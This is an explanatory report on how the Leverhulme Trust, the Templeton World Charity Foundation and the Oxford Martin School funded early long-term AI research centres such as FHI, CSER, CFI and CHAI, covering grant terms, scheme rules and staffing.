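# Leverhulme, Templeton and other conventional funders of early long-term AI research centres

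## Which research centres and which funders are in question?

The Leverhulme Trust, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and a few other general research funders funded some of the first university centres that studied the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Long-term AI research looks at systems much more capable than those of its day, up to human level and beyond. Four centres did much of the early academic work: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the field's money before 2023 came from other sources, chiefly technology donors who already worried about AI.

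### The four centres

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives an insider's history. The early staff worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a major focus only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI had about 40 staff at its peak. It closed in April 2024, after its host faculty froze its hiring and fundraising and then declined to renew the remaining contracts.

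CSER began with a chance meeting between Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had co-founded Skype. Tallinn told Price that in his pessimistic moments he thought an accident involving AI was a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. According to the University of Cambridge's announcement of the centre, Price was struck that someone so established in the industry took the matter seriously. He introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, who had already written a book on catastrophic risk, *Our Final Century* (2003). Price accepted that the subject could sound like science fiction, and he thought this made matters worse, because if the risks were real, embarrassment would keep serious scholars from studying them. Cambridge's name was supposed to help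 overcome that embarrassment.

The three men announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding. According to the acting manager's 2013 *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a gift from Tallinn was paying for workshops, lectures and staff time to write grant applications, and the group had applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme. The first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. They worked on biological and environmental risks as well as AI.

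CFI grew out of a proposal that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, developed with colleagues there. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) announced a separate centre under Price and the machine-learning professor Zoubin Ghahramani. Cambridge led the centre as its hub, and other universities ran funded parts of the work as spokes. Bostrom led the spoke at Oxford, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell the one at Berkeley. CFI opened in October 2016 with a wider remit than CSER's work on AI catastrophe, including nearer-term issues such as autonomous weapons. Since 2023 both Cambridge centres have belonged to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

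Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, launched CHAI in August 2016 to work on the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what people value. Its largest grant came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had made AI risk a priority. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) also lists about $1.5 million, roughly a tenth of the CFI award, that Russell was to receive from the Leverhulme Trust over ten years.

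The four centres shared people, so they were not independent cases. Bostrom and Russell each ran a centre of their own and a spoke of CFI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was an administrator at FHI before he helped set up CSER. A grant to one centre could pay for people at another.

### Conventional and field-aligned funders

A conventional funder is a trust, foundation, university endowment or public research council that funds scholarship across many fields and was not set up to reduce risks from AI. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, is the clearest example. It does not usually set priorities or themes, and it judges proposals on their quality, significance and originality, according to the University of Manchester's guide for applicants, *The Leverhulme Trust*. It spent about £118 million in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *The Leverhulme Trust*, so £10 million over ten years is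 a modest commitment for the trust, though it was a very large one for the centres.

A field-aligned funder gives money for AI risk work because it already regards that risk as a priority. Examples are Tallinn and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

Two funders are hard to classify under these definitions. In 2005, James Martin, an expert on digital technology, gave Oxford the money for what is now the Oxford Martin School. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom heard that Martin meant to fund research on the future and made his case to the university's development office, and a small part of the gift went to start FHI. Martin spoke publicly about problems that could threaten humanity's future, and Sandberg remembers him taking a special interest in FHI and arguing for it on his visits to Oxford. One could call him field-aligned on motive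 alone.

The range of things Martin paid for counts against that. CORDIS's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a notice from the European Commission's research information service, lists institutes for ageing, environmental change and the future of the mind among the School's first, and concerns ranging from food shortages to war. The School was a general research endowment inside a university, so its grants to FHI count as conventional. By Sandberg's figures, it supplied 60 per cent of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016. Not counting Martin as a conventional funder would therefore remove from any total the largest conventional contribution to the oldest of the four centres.

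The Templeton World Charity Foundation belongs with the conventional funders more clearly than Martin does, although its spiritual commitments raise a different doubt. The investor Sir John Templeton set up three charities to pursue what he called "new spiritual information", meaning progress in understanding human nature and ultimate reality with the tools of science. The foundation's *Sir John Templeton* still describes the aim as dialogue between science and spirituality. These commitments are not about AI, and the foundation's entry for *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* classes its first CSER grant under "Other Charitable Purposes".

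### Governance, technical safety and philosophy

These funders supported centres where lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists worked together, and none of them funded AI governance separately. Any estimate of how much governance received therefore depends on which work counts as governance.

AI governance researchers study the laws, institutions, norms and policies that shape how people build and use AI. CFI's early project on the prospects for regulating autonomous weapons is an example. Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended. For example, "The Off-Switch Game", a November 2016 paper by Russell and three colleagues, analyses mathematically when a machine would let a person switch it off. The paper is listed in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Philosophers of AI ask what such systems are, and whether they could think or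 feel. An example is Henry Shevlin's research at CFI on consciousness and the cognitive capacities of AI, described in Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*.

FHI's history shows why the first two became separate. Sandberg writes that its researchers concluded a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting developers to build and deploy safe systems was a different set of problems. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined to start a Governance of AI Program, which became FHI's largest team.

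CFI combined governance with other research from the start, so the whole £10 million cannot be counted as governance funding. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* named six of the centre's first projects. Two, on autonomous weapons and on policy and responsible innovation, are plainly governance. A third, on the value alignment problem, is technical. The other three, on kinds of intelligence, on agents and persons, and on the relation of science and value to the future of intelligence, are mostly philosophical, judging by their titles.

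Other people's counts also define the field differently. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early survey of budgets, includes a category for AI "strategy", which overlaps with governance, but leaves out people working on near-term AI policy. The survey could therefore exclude the weapons project even if the project counts as governance research.

### How a university centre lives on money

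A new centre usually starts with a seed gift, a small sum that pays a few people while they look for more funding. CSER's seed gift came from Tallinn.

A project grant pays for a defined piece of work, from which the funder expects certain outputs. FHI's first large project, from 2006 to 2008, was the Oxford part of a European study of human enhancement. Sandberg describes the staff producing the required "deliverables" while protecting time for the questions they cared about more.

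A term grant also runs for a fixed period, but it can support a whole centre and a changing list of projects. An endowment, by contrast, is capital that the recipient keeps and invests. According to the Charity Commission's guidance *Permanent endowment*, charities in England and Wales must keep the endowed property and, where it is an investment, may spend only the income.

CFI's £10 million was a term grant, though some reference pages list it as an endowment. C2D3's *Restricted Call*, a Cambridge notice about the Leverhulme scheme, gives the terms as up to £1 million a year for between five and ten years, and Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, calls the award "a 10-year £10 million grant". Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in the announcement that the team would try to build longer-lasting funding on top, which would have been odd if the centre already had a permanent endowment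 of that size.

An endowment supports much less annual spending than the same sum spent over a decade. If a university invests £10 million and spends 4 per cent of it each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the centre has £400,000 a year indefinitely. Spending the £10 million over ten years would give it £1 million a year. An endowment would have to be £25 million to provide that much. Leverhulme's money paid for a larger CFI for a decade, after which the centre would need new funding.

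Oxford combined the two forms. The Oxford Martin School describes Martin's 2005 gift as a $100 million endowment, and CORDIS reported that it would yield £3 million a year indefinitely. But the School funded nearly all its institutes for three years at a time. FHI was also set up for three years at first, and it had no permanent income of its own despite the School's endowment.

Overheads, or indirect costs, are the share of libraries, computing services and faculty offices that a research project uses without paying for directly. University of Leeds' *Costing and Pricing* stresses that they are real costs, not a form of profit. Funders differ widely in how much of them they cover. UKRI, the British public research funder, usually pays 80 per cent of a project's full economic cost, which includes overheads. Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* caps them for universities at 10 per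 cent of direct costs. The Leverhulme Trust pays none, according to guidance for another of its schemes that the University of Worcester (2025) posted.

For a project with £100,000 of direct costs and an illustrative £50,000 of overheads, UKRI would pay £120,000, Open Philanthropy £110,000 and Leverhulme £100,000. With Leverhulme, the university would have to find the whole £50,000 elsewhere.

A Leverhulme centre requires more than that. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) tells its departments that the trust pays for only a limited amount of senior academics' time, and suggests that the host offer about one doctoral studentship for every £1 million awarded. The terms in 2015 may have differed in detail, but if they were similar, Cambridge was putting in a good deal of its own money, and an unenthusiastic university could not have opened such a centre.

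### Why these grants count as exceptions

Before 2023 the field relied mainly on Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, and Elon Musk's donation to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that passed the money on as research grants. Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good. It became FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and when it backed CHAI it knew of nobody else likely to provide substantial funding soon. The conventional grants are exceptions to that pattern, though less so in the early years. AI Impacts found that FHI and one other institute did almost all AI safety work in 2014, when the Martin School was still FHI's main source of money.

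The table leaves out seed gifts and gives the first major grant to each centre.

| Centre | Founded | First major grant | Funder | Type of funder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | 2005 | £1.3 million, 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School | Conventional (hard case) | Sandberg |
| CSER, Cambridge | 2012 | $2.7 million, October 2015 to September 2018 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | Conventional | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
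| CFI, Cambridge | Announced December 2015, opened October 2016 | £10 million over ten years | Leverhulme Trust | Conventional | Price |
| CHAI, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5.6 million over five years, from 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Field-aligned | Open Philanthropy |

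## How did the Leverhulme Trust come to fund an AI centre at Cambridge?

In December 2014 the Leverhulme Trust opened a competition for large research centres and let applicants choose the subject. A year later it picked four winners, including a Cambridge proposal on the long-term effects of AI.

### Lord Leverhulme's money

The first Viscount Leverhulme, who made his fortune in soap, died in 1925 and left part of his shareholding in Lever Brothers in trust. According to the Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024* (2024), the will directed the income to certain trade charities and to scholarships for research and education. Lever Brothers later became part of Unilever. In 1983 the High Court approved splitting the charity. A separate body took over the trade charities, with its own Unilever shares, and the Leverhulme Trust has since dealt only with research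 and education.

At the end of 2024 the Trust held about £4 billion, and roughly half of its investments were still Unilever shares. It does no fundraising, so its trustees can fund subjects that no living donor or government minister has asked for.

In October 2013 the Trust's director, the sociologist Gordon Marshall, explained how it awarded grants in a talk at the University of Kent. According to a Kent research manager's write-up, Fundermental's *Notes from Leverhulme Visit, October 2013* (2013), Marshall said that 96 per cent of awards were in responsive mode, meaning that applicants choose the topic and the funder judges the proposals it receives. The exceptions were grants of up to £1.75 million in areas the trustees had identified.

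Marshall described the Trust as a "small peer review shop off Fleet Street". Its 14 staff handled about 4,000 applications a year, while the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder, had 125 staff for 800 applications. An office that small could hardly keep its own specialists on AI, or on most other subjects. It relied on outside academics to review proposals and on a small group of academic advisers. The trustees had the final say.

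The reviewers judge proposals on their originality, importance, significance and merit. The Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2020* (2020) defines "importance" as enabling further research and "significance" as mattering to people outside a single field. Neither criterion concerns the number of lives at stake. The Trust also particularly welcomes proposals that reflect a personal vision, take appropriate risks, depart from established ways of working or cross disciplinary boundaries. A reviewer could recommend an AI centre on these grounds without believing that AI was dangerous.

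The Trust also had more money to give away than a few years earlier. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE LEVERHULME TRUST* shows its income rising from £59 million in 2010 to £79 million in 2014. Spending varied more, partly because some schemes run only every third year. It was £54 million in 2013 and £85 million in 2014. In 2015 the Trust awarded about £110 million.

### One bid per university

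The Trust announced its Research Centres scheme on 10 December 2014. In its January newsletter, the Leverhulme Trust (2015) offered each centre up to £10 million over ten years, nearly six times the ceiling on the themed grants that Marshall had described at Kent. It asked for "bold, 'disruptive' thinking" that would transform understanding of a topic significant to contemporary societies. It expected centres to combine several disciplines and was willing to accept somewhat higher risk. Each UK university could lead only one bid.

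That limit led universities to hold internal contests. In Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), the same research manager describes one. The manager worked from the Trust's "somewhat scant guidelines", asked academics for three-page expressions of interest and gave them a month and a half. Ten groups submitted proposals. A cross-faculty panel had to choose between ideas that had almost nothing in common, and the manager then wrote to congratulate one group and console the other nine.

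It was unclear what the Trust wanted. The manager understood the guidelines to require a centre that was realistic but had no equivalent anywhere in the world. When an academic asked what "disruptive thinking" meant, the manager telephoned the Trust. Its staff were surprised that the phrase puzzled anyone, and said they meant something out of the ordinary that would change how people think and work.

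The manager resented effectively having to do the funder's work. The complaint seems fair, though so small an office probably couldn't otherwise have coped with bids on every subject from every university. Because Cambridge could lead only one bid, the Trust's reviewers received the AI proposal as the university's single choice from all its departments. Three years earlier, when CSER's founders announced their centre, they had worried that the subject was too embarrassing for serious scholars.

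### The Cambridge proposal

Price led the bid and worked on it with Ó hÉigeartaigh at CSER. The Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), also at Cambridge, had a large part in it too. Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* credits both centres with "pivotal roles", and Price said that a proposal on this scale would have been impossible without CRASSH. Ghahramani became deputy director of the new centre.

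CSER had very little research of its own to support the bid, since its first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015. But it had people who knew the field and had time to write applications. Jaan Tallinn's seed gift paid for that time in 2013. If it still did in 2015, a donor who shared the field's aims helped pay for the application that won the field's largest grant from a conventional funder.

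The call also came at a good time. In January 2015, a few weeks after the call opened, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the long-term future of AI, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants that month. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that CFI would build on the conference's agenda. The applicants could therefore point to an emerging field that included well-known computer scientists but did not yet have a large university centre.

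The team proposed CFI as a separate centre with a broader remit, rather than as an extension of CSER. The Trust's preferences probably encouraged this. According to the University of Manchester's guide for applicants, bids to support the "continuing activity" of established research groups are less suited to the Trust. The Trust also wanted something with no equivalent elsewhere, and CSER and FHI already studied catastrophic risk from AI. A centre on the future of intelligence in general was easier to present as new. Including FHI's director as a partner also made it harder to object that Oxford was already doing the work.

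The one-bid rule restricted only the lead applicant, so Oxford and Imperial could each join the Cambridge bid as a spoke and still lead one of their own. Bostrom added a second philosopher to the bid. Shanahan and Russell were AI researchers, and Russell also gave the centre a partner in the United States, where much of the technology was being built.

The spokes would also employ researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected about ten new postdoctoral posts across Cambridge, Oxford, Berkeley, Imperial and elsewhere. He thought the length of the grant mattered most, because ten years of funding would help make the subject one in which talented people could expect lasting careers.

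### The award

The other winners were centres for forensic science at Dundee under Sue Black, for functional materials design at Liverpool under Andrew Cooper, and for climate change mitigation at Sheffield under David Beerling. If each of the four centres received the full £10 million, the total was £40 million, more than a third of what the Trust awarded that year.

The Leverhulme Trust (2016) described each centre in a sentence. For Price's centre at Cambridge, it stressed the creation of "a new interdisciplinary research field" concerned with AI's long-term effects, and did not mention risk, safety or policy. The Trust did make a large claim for the Sheffield centre, which it introduced as a response to one of the greatest challenges facing humanity. In his public statement, Marshall did not single out AI. He presented all four awards as a vote of confidence in British researchers at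 a time when money for scholarly inquiry was short.

CFI stood out in the first round because it was the only one of the four with a philosopher at its head. When the Trust ran the competition again in 2018, it noted in its call that many of the earlier proposals had combined disciplines but framed their subjects mainly in terms of the physical and life sciences. It hoped that new bids would bring in the social sciences and humanities "more authentically", something the Cambridge proposal had already done.

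When Cambridge announced the award on 3 December 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the first task was to hire an executive director, who would start in October 2016, the month CFI opened. Research posts would most likely begin in April 2017, sixteen months after the announcement, so CFI's output in 2016 is a poor measure of what the grant could achieve.

### What the money could be spent on

The University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round*, a notice to its own academics, gives the fullest statement of the scheme's rules, but it describes the second round. Some of those rules may not yet have applied to CFI, but the scheme has changed little. When the fourth round opened in 2024, Research Professional News reported that it would run on "markedly similar lines" to the previous competitions. Some evidence from 2015 also shows which rules were already in place.

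| Rule in the 2018 call | In force for the first round? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £1 million a year for five to ten years | Yes, as to the ceiling | The launch notice offered up to £10 million over ten years |
| One bid per university as lead applicant | Yes | The launch notice stated the rule |
| At least 75 per cent for research staff, the rest for associated costs | Probably | First-round applicants had to separate staff costs from associated costs |
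| No overheads or infrastructure | Almost certainly | The Trust gave this as a general limit on what it may fund |
| A review part-way through the grant | Not established | The launch notice did not mention one |
| No follow-on grant in normal circumstances | Probably | The Trust generally discourages bids to continue existing work |

The evidence for the staffing rule is limited but fairly good. In early 2015 the research manager received a question about whether a film-maker counted as a staff cost or an associated cost. An applicant would have had little reason to ask unless the guidelines treated the two differently. The Leverhulme Trust's *Research Project Grants Guidance for Outline Applications 2025* (2025), which covers the Trust's main scheme, has the same division and the same 75 per cent minimum. The rule looks like a long-standing practice of the Trust, although the exact percentage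 in 2015 is an inference.

In 2018, "research staff" covered research assistants, postgraduate students and the cost of replacing professors' teaching. The remaining quarter could go towards travel, consumables, and technical or computing support. The host university had to provide the offices, but a government fund contributes towards universities' overheads on charity-funded research.

The rule on follow-on grants matters most for what happened to CFI later. In 2018 the Trust encouraged centres to seek other funders during its grant, and said that continuing afterwards would be up to the centre or its university. Ó hÉigeartaigh's promise in 2015 to build longer-lasting funding on top of the grant suggests the Cambridge team already expected this.

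### How many researchers £10 million could employ

The 75 per cent rule required CFI to spend at least £750,000 of its £1 million a year on research staff, which left no more than £250,000 for everything else. If a postdoctoral researcher cost £50,000 a year, including the employer's pension and National Insurance contributions, £750,000 would have paid for 15 people. The £50,000 figure is only illustrative, but reasonable for the time.

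The team announced about ten posts, which fits the rules well. Ten researchers would have cost £500,000 a year and left £250,000 of the staff budget for doctoral students, replacement teaching and, if the Trust counted the post as research staff, the executive director. When the Trust made the award, £10 million therefore meant roughly ten early-career researchers in at least four universities.

Part of the grant went to other universities. Russell's share was about $1.5 million over ten years, or about £100,000 a year at the exchange rate in the announcement. That would have paid for two researchers at the illustrative British rate, and probably fewer in California. If Oxford and Imperial received similar amounts, which is a guess, about £700,000 a year remained for Cambridge.

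Pay rises would have reduced these numbers over time. In budget advice published in May 2015, while the first competition was under way, the Leverhulme Trust (2015) told applicants to most of its schemes to leave future pay awards out of their salary budgets. It said it would try to cover inflation, but only up to the maximum value of a grant. CFI already had the maximum, so on those terms the Trust could not add anything.

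If pay rose by 3 per cent a year, again an illustrative rate, the £50,000 researcher would cost about £65,000 in the tenth year. The same £750,000 would then employ 11 or 12 people instead of 15. If the centre kept its ten researchers, the amount left for other staff would fall from £250,000 to just under £100,000. The ten-year grant gave CFI security, but it also fixed the budget in cash terms in 2015, so the centre would have needed other money to stay the same size.

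### Policy research and advocacy

The Trust leaves the choice of topic open but excludes some kinds of research. It does not fund medical research because other funders already spend heavily on it. Two other exclusions are directly relevant to AI governance. In the University of Manchester's wording, the Trust does not support policy-driven research whose principal objective is "to assemble an evidence base for immediate policy initiatives", or research in which advocacy is "an explicit component".

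These exclusions very probably applied to the first centres competition. The Manchester guide is undated, but Marshall gave the same list at Kent in October 2013, fourteen months before the launch. He said government should pay for policy-driven research, and also ruled out "advocacy" projects. The Trust's guidance for 2025 still excludes both, mainly on the ground that other funders have large sums for such work. A later notice about the centres scheme from C2D3 at Cambridge refers applicants to the Trust's general list of research it does not fund.

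The Trust more likely assumed that its general rules applied to its largest grants than suspended them. There is some evidence that it held centres to a looser standard than ordinary projects, since the launch notice of January 2015 did not mention the exclusions and the 2018 call named only medical ones. But the 2018 passage is about topics, whereas the exclusions of policy-driven research and advocacy concern the purpose of a study. A centre may choose AI regulation as its topic and still have to show that it is not gathering evidence for a bill already before Parliament.

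The rule on policy was a fairly mild restriction on CFI because it applies only to research whose principal purpose is to inform an immediate policy initiative. It would allow research on how states might regulate autonomous weapons over the coming decades, but probably not a study that a government department wanted for next year's legislation. The rule on advocacy is stricter because it applies whenever advocacy is an explicit component of the research. A project that included a campaign for a weapons ban would break that rule even if most of the work were scholarly.

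The other winners suggest that the Trust accepted practical aims within a programme of long-term research. It expected the Dundee centre to overcome inertia in forensic science and to engage with people at national and international level, and the whole purpose of the Sheffield centre was to limit climate change. CFI's founders had practical hopes too. Ghahramani said that its researchers would help to guide the future of the technology, and Ó hÉigeartaigh listed the responsible development of technology among its themes.

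Still, the selection process gave applicants little reason to put policy first. Marshall had told his audience at Kent that the Trust had no interest in claims of impact, so promising to change the law on AI would not have helped a bid and might have raised doubts about its eligibility. A proposal for a new academic field matched what the Trust said it wanted. The Trust also encouraged centres to find additional funders, so once a centre was running, its staff could seek money elsewhere for more immediate policy work.

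## What did the Templeton World Charity Foundation pay for at Cambridge?

The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave CSER $4,351,103 in two grants for research on catastrophic risks in general, including AI. The first grant began in October 2015, two months before Cambridge announced the Leverhulme award, and the second ended in November 2022. The foundation also gave CFI a much smaller grant for work on AI.

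### The Templeton charities

Sir John Templeton set up the Templeton World Charity Foundation in 1996. It is based in Nassau in the Bahamas, where he lived from the late 1960s. People often confuse it with the John Templeton Foundation, a larger charity he set up in Pennsylvania in 1987. The larger foundation held about $3.6 billion at the end of 2024, according to its tax return, and gave away $134 million that year, according to Grantable's *John Templeton Foundation*. The third charity in the group is the Templeton Religion Trust.

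Sir John wrote a list of subjects into the Nassau foundation's charter to guide the search for "new spiritual information", and the foundation still sorts its grants by them. The largest is "Big Questions", which receives more than 60 per cent of the foundation's resources, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Core Funding Areas*. It covers human nature, the fundamental laws of the natural world, and the divine. The foundation's *Our Purpose* lists five more subjects, which are character virtues, individual freedom and free markets, genetics, genius, and voluntary family planning. The charter's list does not include catastrophic risk or AI.

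### The first grant: a method for studying extreme risks

Grant 0128, "Managing Extreme Technological Risk", provided $2,744,668 from October 2015 to September 2018, with Huw Price as director. That is about $915,000 a year, or £610,000 at the exchange rate in the CFI announcement. CSER received about three-fifths as much a year from this one grant as CFI would receive from Leverhulme.

In the summary published by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the applicants wrote that humanity had lived for decades with the threat of nuclear war. They argued that newer technologies might put the power to do catastrophic harm in "dangerously few human hands", and that AI might take it out of human hands altogether. They said these extreme technological risks were hard to assess because scientists had paid them little serious attention.

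The applicants proposed to develop a method for dealing with such risks. They had a preliminary model of the components needed to study and manage them, and planned to carry out parts of it and revise it based on what worked and what didn't. Horizon-scanning, the systematic search for early signs of new threats, shows how this could work. The researcher responsible for it was to run at least one scan and help develop a public register of extreme risks, and also to find out which scanning techniques were good at detecting such risks early, according to a 2018 job advertisement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Horizon-scanning and Foresight Research Associate*.

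CSER's broader hypothesis for the project was that experts from different disciplines would find new insights and approaches by working together in one centre with close links to technologists and policymakers. This would have been difficult to test, because almost any interesting result would have supported it and the project had no differently organised centre for comparison.

CSER had planned much of this work before the grant began. In March, its notice *New research vacancies at CSER* (2015) had advertised up to four posts on a two-year project with a similar name. Possible topics included the ethics of extreme risk with the economist Partha Dasgupta, horizon-scanning with the conservation scientist William Sutherland, and responsible innovation with Robert Doubleday. The Templeton project later included all three.

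A fuller version of the advertisement, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Postdoctoral researcher*, divided the centre's research into two strands. One was for developing a general method for managing extreme risks, and the other was for analysing particular dangers, with AI listed first. The March project belonged mainly to the first strand, and CSER described the Templeton posts in the same way. The foundation was therefore paying mostly for methods that researchers might apply to AI, rather than for a research programme on AI itself.

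### Which posts concerned AI

In October 2015 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2015) advertised posts for three researchers and an academic project manager. The table adds the horizon-scanning subproject and matches the work to the staff the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2016) listed the following summer. The match for Julius Weitzdörfer is a guess based on his field, law and governance.

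| Subproject or post | Main task | Researcher in 2016 | AI in the job description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of extreme technological risk | Examine the limits of cost-benefit analysis, the interests of future generations, and small probabilities of very large payoffs | SJ Beard | Not mentioned |
| Extreme risk and the culture of science | Ask whether ordinary scientific practice suits the management of such risks, and how to adjust it | Adrian Currie | Not mentioned |
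| Responsible innovation and extreme technological risk | Find ways to make developers more aware of risk without discouraging innovation, and study the role of regulation | Probably Julius Weitzdörfer | One of three example technologies |
| Horizon-scanning and foresight | Detect extreme risks early | Bonnie Wintle | Not mentioned |
| Academic project manager | Coordinate the projects, help raise money, and work with industry and policymakers | Catherine Rhodes | Not mentioned |

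Responsible innovation was the only subproject whose description pointed towards AI governance. Its researcher was to study how earlier technologies had been governed and what different forms of regulation could do. AI appeared in the description only as an example, alongside biotechnology and geoengineering.

The grant did support some work related to AI outside these descriptions. Yang Liu, a logician, joined CSER in October 2015 to work on decision theory, the study of rational choice, as it applies to long-term AI. CSER recruited him in the earlier round, for which it did not name a funder. But the foundation lists among the grant's results two papers in his field, on whether an agent who is still deciding what to do can also estimate how likely she is to do it. This question arises both for people and for machines that reason about their own choices, and a philosopher with no interest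 in AI could have written both papers.

The project manager's post was more valuable to CSER than its place in the table suggests. When CSER advertised the post, Ó hÉigeartaigh called this kind of role the centre's biggest bottleneck. In 2016 he wrote that most of CSER's grants did not allow it to hire for operational roles such as project management and communications. Templeton's grant did allow it to hire for at least this post.

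The four posts advertised in October do not account for the whole £610,000 grant. At an illustrative £50,000 a year each, they would have cost £200,000. The rest could have paid for other researchers, senior academics' time, events and overheads. For example, CSER's 2018 conference on catastrophic risk was part of the project, although another foundation helped fund its workshops, according to CSER's conference report.

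Ó hÉigeartaigh said the work leaned towards philosophy and social science partly because CSER's first successful grants reflected its initial reputation and leadership. He expected later grants to pay for more scientists and technologists. CFI was another reason for CSER to hire few AI specialists. In the same update, he said CFI would soon recruit five postdoctoral researchers at Cambridge to work on technical AI safety, forecasts of AI progress, AI policy and philosophy.

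### Fourteen months between grants

The first grant was due to end on 30 September 2018, and the second began on 1 December 2019. CSER had warned in its 2016 update that its overall funding would end in September 2018 without new money.

The Templeton project nevertheless continued. In September 2018 CSER was still recruiting for the horizon-scanning subproject, for a post funded until August 2020. Luke Kemp, who had a background in international relations and climate policy, took the job, according to CSER's report to its management board later that year. The foundation may have let CSER spend the rest of the first grant late, or other donors may have taken over. The latter is plausible because CSER had by then found several new supporters. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced in *Fundraising Success* a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust for 2019 to 2024, with matching money from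 other donors. They thanked ten funders by name, including the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

### The second grant: a science of global risk

Grant 0367 provided $1,606,435 over three years, about 41 per cent less than the first grant. Martin Rees, who had won the Templeton Prize in 2011, directed it. In *A Science of Global Risk*, the Templeton World Charity Foundation called the earlier work a "pilot project", though CSER had called it its flagship.

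The second project rested on the idea that global risks do not arise in isolation, so researchers who study only climate change or only nuclear war will miss the connections. It had three strands:

- **Forecasting and modelling:** The researchers would build tools to forecast global risks and to model how one affects another.
- **Practical solutions:** They would develop policy proposals together with the people who might use them.
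- **The user community:** They would bring more people in government, industry and civil society into the work of managing risk.

In the strand on practical solutions, CSER wanted concrete proposals that governments could carry out "within the existing policy landscape". This work was much closer to day-to-day government than the Leverhulme Trust's rules encouraged, and a project built around such proposals might well have been ineligible for Leverhulme money.

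By March 2020 CSER had filled three posts, none of them on AI, according to its progress report. Clarissa Rios Rojas, a molecular biologist who had worked on security policy in Geneva, took the public policy post. Lara Mani was to test which ways of communicating global risks lead people to act. For her doctorate she had developed video games that taught people in the Eastern Caribbean about volcanoes. Catherine Richards, an engineer, became Rees's part-time research assistant.

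### How AI lost its place at the front

In the summary of the 2015 grant, the applicants listed AI first among their examples of dangerous technologies and gave only AI its own sentence. In the 2019 summary, AI came last of three examples, after pandemics and biodiversity loss, and was mentioned only as "the malicious use of artificial intelligence".

That phrase also narrows the subject to malicious use, meaning people using AI to do harm. The 2015 applicants had worried about this too, but they had also worried that humans would lose control of AI altogether. The description of the second grant no longer mentions loss of control, which is a central concern of long-term AI research.

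The most likely explanation is a division of labour within Cambridge. By the time of the second grant, Ó hÉigeartaigh was leading a joint programme of CSER and CFI called AI: Futures and Responsibility. He and the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo recruited a computer scientist, John Burden, to study the risks of artificial general intelligence, and paid for the post from a separate grant, so CSER could keep working on advanced AI without asking Templeton for the money. The wording may come from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a prominent 2018 report of which Shahar Avin of CSER was joint lead author.

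Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk with the University of Cambridge (video)* (2021) came out in July, halfway through the second grant, and lists AI with biological and environmental dangers as one of the three main threats to life on Earth. It is poor evidence of how the foundation saw AI that year, and so poor evidence against any decline, because the interviews were probably some years old. The people interviewed appear under job titles from the first grant. Rhodes, for instance, is still the project manager, although she had become executive director by the time CSER announced its funding for 2019 to 2024.

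### The foundation's other grants on AI

The foundation gave CFI a grant of $229,960, which ran from December 2018 to July 2021. Kanta Dihal directed the project, which the foundation's *Global AI Narratives* describes as a study of the stories that people outside the United States and Europe tell about AI. Her team planned ten regional workshops with scholars, artists and communicators. In earlier work at CFI and the Royal Society, the investigators had found that English-language stories focus on humanlike robots and distort policy debates. They thought this mattered because public perceptions would largely determine how different countries develop, use and regulate AI. The project therefore had a governance purpose, although most of the work was cultural research.

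The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave Jesus College, Cambridge, $195,421 for three conferences between August 2017 and July 2019. According to the foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, John Cornwell wanted to bring machine-learning researchers together with scholars of the humanities and religion. The last conference was to discuss what machine learning might mean for the soul, religious faith and the virtues. That topic was much closer to Sir John Templeton's interests than anything at CSER.

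| Grant | Recipient | Period | Sum | Funding area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
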